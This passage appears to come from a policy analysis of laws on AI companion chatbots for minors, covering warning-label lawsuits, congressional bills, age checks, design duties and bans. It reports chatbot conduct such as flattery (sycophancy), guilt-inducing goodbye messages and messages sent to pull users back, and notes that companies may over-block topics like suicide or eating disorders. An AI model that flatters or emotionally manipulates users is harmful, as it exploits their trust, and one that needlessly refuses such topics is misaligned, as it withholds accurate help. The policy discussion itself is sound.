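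NetChoice makes a similar argument about social media. In its complaint against Minnesota's warning label law, it calls the effects on mental health "the subject of intense scholarly and social debate" (quoted in MediaPost's *NetChoice Presses Court To Block Minnesota Warning Label Law*, 2026). Minnesota's attorney general is defending the law. In the New York case, NetChoice argues that the state is forcing companies "to speak the state's preferred message" and cites the order against Colorado, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*. None of these cases has a final ruling, so the Supreme Court's position on such warnings is unknown.

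Wendy Parmet, a law professor at Northeastern, told Ratnam that states will probably have to show that overuse causes harm, as tobacco regulators did. That is harder to show for a product whose algorithms change every week. It would be harder still for AI companions, which researchers have studied for much less time than social media.

Under current law, the notices that are easiest to defend may be the least useful. "You are talking to AI" would probably survive a legal challenge because it is true and hardly anyone disputes it, but it made no difference in the experiments with adults, who already knew. "This app may harm your mental health" would tell some users something new, but it would be harder to defend because companies would dispute it.

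A notice about how the product works might avoid this problem. For example, a regulator could check in the app whether "This companion sends messages to bring you back" is true. A teenager would also learn more from such a notice than from a general warning, although nobody has tested its effect.

Legislators can't assume that a warning label is legally safer than a restriction. Texas required pornography sites to check ages and display health warnings. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked the warnings but allowed the age checks, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2025. Masnick and Gellis, who write for the technology site Techdirt and oppose such laws, report that another appeals court upheld Ohio's limits on minors' use of social media in June 2026. But chatbots carry far more lawful speech than pornography sites, so an age check for them could fare worse in court.

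### Bills in Congress

No federal law yet settles these questions. The KIDS Act, which the House passed in June 2026, includes duties for chatbots and would require the Federal Trade Commission to publish guidance on using them safely. A Senate committee then advanced four competing bills on chatbots and addictive design, and several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. The House and Senate still had not agreed as of 9 October, Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) reports. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

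The proposals differ in how far they go beyond disclosure. The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors and require age checks to enforce the ban. The CHATBOT Act would require family accounts for children under 13 that let parents set limits. Mullin (2026) opposes the bill on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*.

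*Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are also trying to get state rules worded to exempt some of their main products. A strict law that exempted general assistants could protect fewer teenagers than a mild one that covered those assistants.

### Age checks, design duties and bans

Rules that go beyond disclosure have costs of their own.

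| Rule | Privacy | Access | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age assurance | Adults may have to show identification or scan their faces | Some adults have no identification, and systems misjudge others | Teenagers can borrow an adult's account or device |
| Design duties | Little cost if the duty covers all users | Companies may block useful conversations to be safe | Users can move to a service that ignores the rule |
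| Ban for minors | Same as age assurance, which a ban needs | Minors lose the benefits along with the risks | Banned teenagers have the most reason to try |

ITIF, the think tank that opposes most of these rules, points out that checking documents is accurate but invasive, while asking for a birth date is private but easy to cheat. Estimating age from a face is a compromise. ITIF cites a 99.3% success rate for 13- to 17-year-olds from Yoti, which sells the technology, but in Yoti's reports that figure is for recognising a teenager as under 25. A service that blocked everyone who looked under 25 would catch nearly all teenagers, but many adults of 19 or 22 would have to prove their age some other way.

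How accurate an age estimate needs to be depends on what happens to the people it misclassifies. An adult mistaken for a minor loses very little by seeing an unnecessary crisis number, but may decide not to ask about an illness if doing so requires uploading a passport. Uncertain age estimates are therefore good enough for mild protections but a weak basis for a ban.

ITIF's preferred "child flag" avoids most of this, because no adult has to prove anything. It also spares parents from checking a rating for every app. But it is optional, and the V-chip trial suggests that many parents would never switch it on. It would work better if devices sold for children came with it switched on.

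ITIF's main objection to design duties is that they are vague. A company that fears a lawsuit over "harm" might stop its chatbot from discussing sexuality, eating disorders or suicide, including with teenagers who need accurate information. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for a technology commission of the Virginia legislature, partly answers this objection by recommending rules about design features rather than content. For example, a rule against guilt-inducing messages when a user says goodbye would not restrict the topics a chatbot can discuss.

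The two also disagree about sycophancy. ITIF calls the term too broad to regulate, because what one user considers flattery another may consider politeness. But it also cites research by Anthropic that found only 9% of answers from its chatbot, Claude, were sycophantic. If a company can define sycophancy well enough to measure it, a regulator could require companies to measure it and publish the results, and perhaps set a limit.

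ITIF also argues that people prefer flattering chatbots, so removing the flattery would remove much of what they value. The California committee draws the opposite conclusion from research that also found this preference. If flattery makes people less willing to repair a conflict but more likely to return to the chatbot, companies have a commercial reason to keep it. The preference is a weak defence of a product for 13-year-olds, because the quality they like is the harmful one, though it is a better argument for letting adults choose.

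ITIF argues that special rules should apply only to products sold as companions, because the risk of becoming emotionally dependent on a shop's chatbot is negligible. JCOTS replies that this distinction makes little sense for policy, since the same technology and design features create the risk in a general assistant. JCOTS is more convincing about ChatGPT, because many teenagers already discuss their feelings with it, while ITIF is more convincing about a chatbot that only recommends shoes. A law could deal with both cases by covering any chatbot that holds open-ended personal conversations.

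ITIF's caution is more convincing on the question of evidence. JCOTS itself acknowledges that little research yet shows that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population. It still recommends legislation, because some users have suffered extreme harm and because voluntary commitments did little to make social media safer. It also recommends that legislators review a law's effects after passing it, which suits rules whose benefits are uncertain.

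That uncertainty matters most for bans. ITIF argues that chatbots can support young people when no friend or counsellor is available, particularly in places with few mental health professionals. A ban would take this help away from teenagers who use chatbots safely, and some of those who don't would move to services with weaker protections. Requiring chatbots to refer users in crisis to help, answer honestly about being AI and not plead with users to stay would do much less harm than a ban if it turned out to be unnecessary. A ban is easier to justify for erotic companions, because minors would lose little and many companies already say they don't want them as users.
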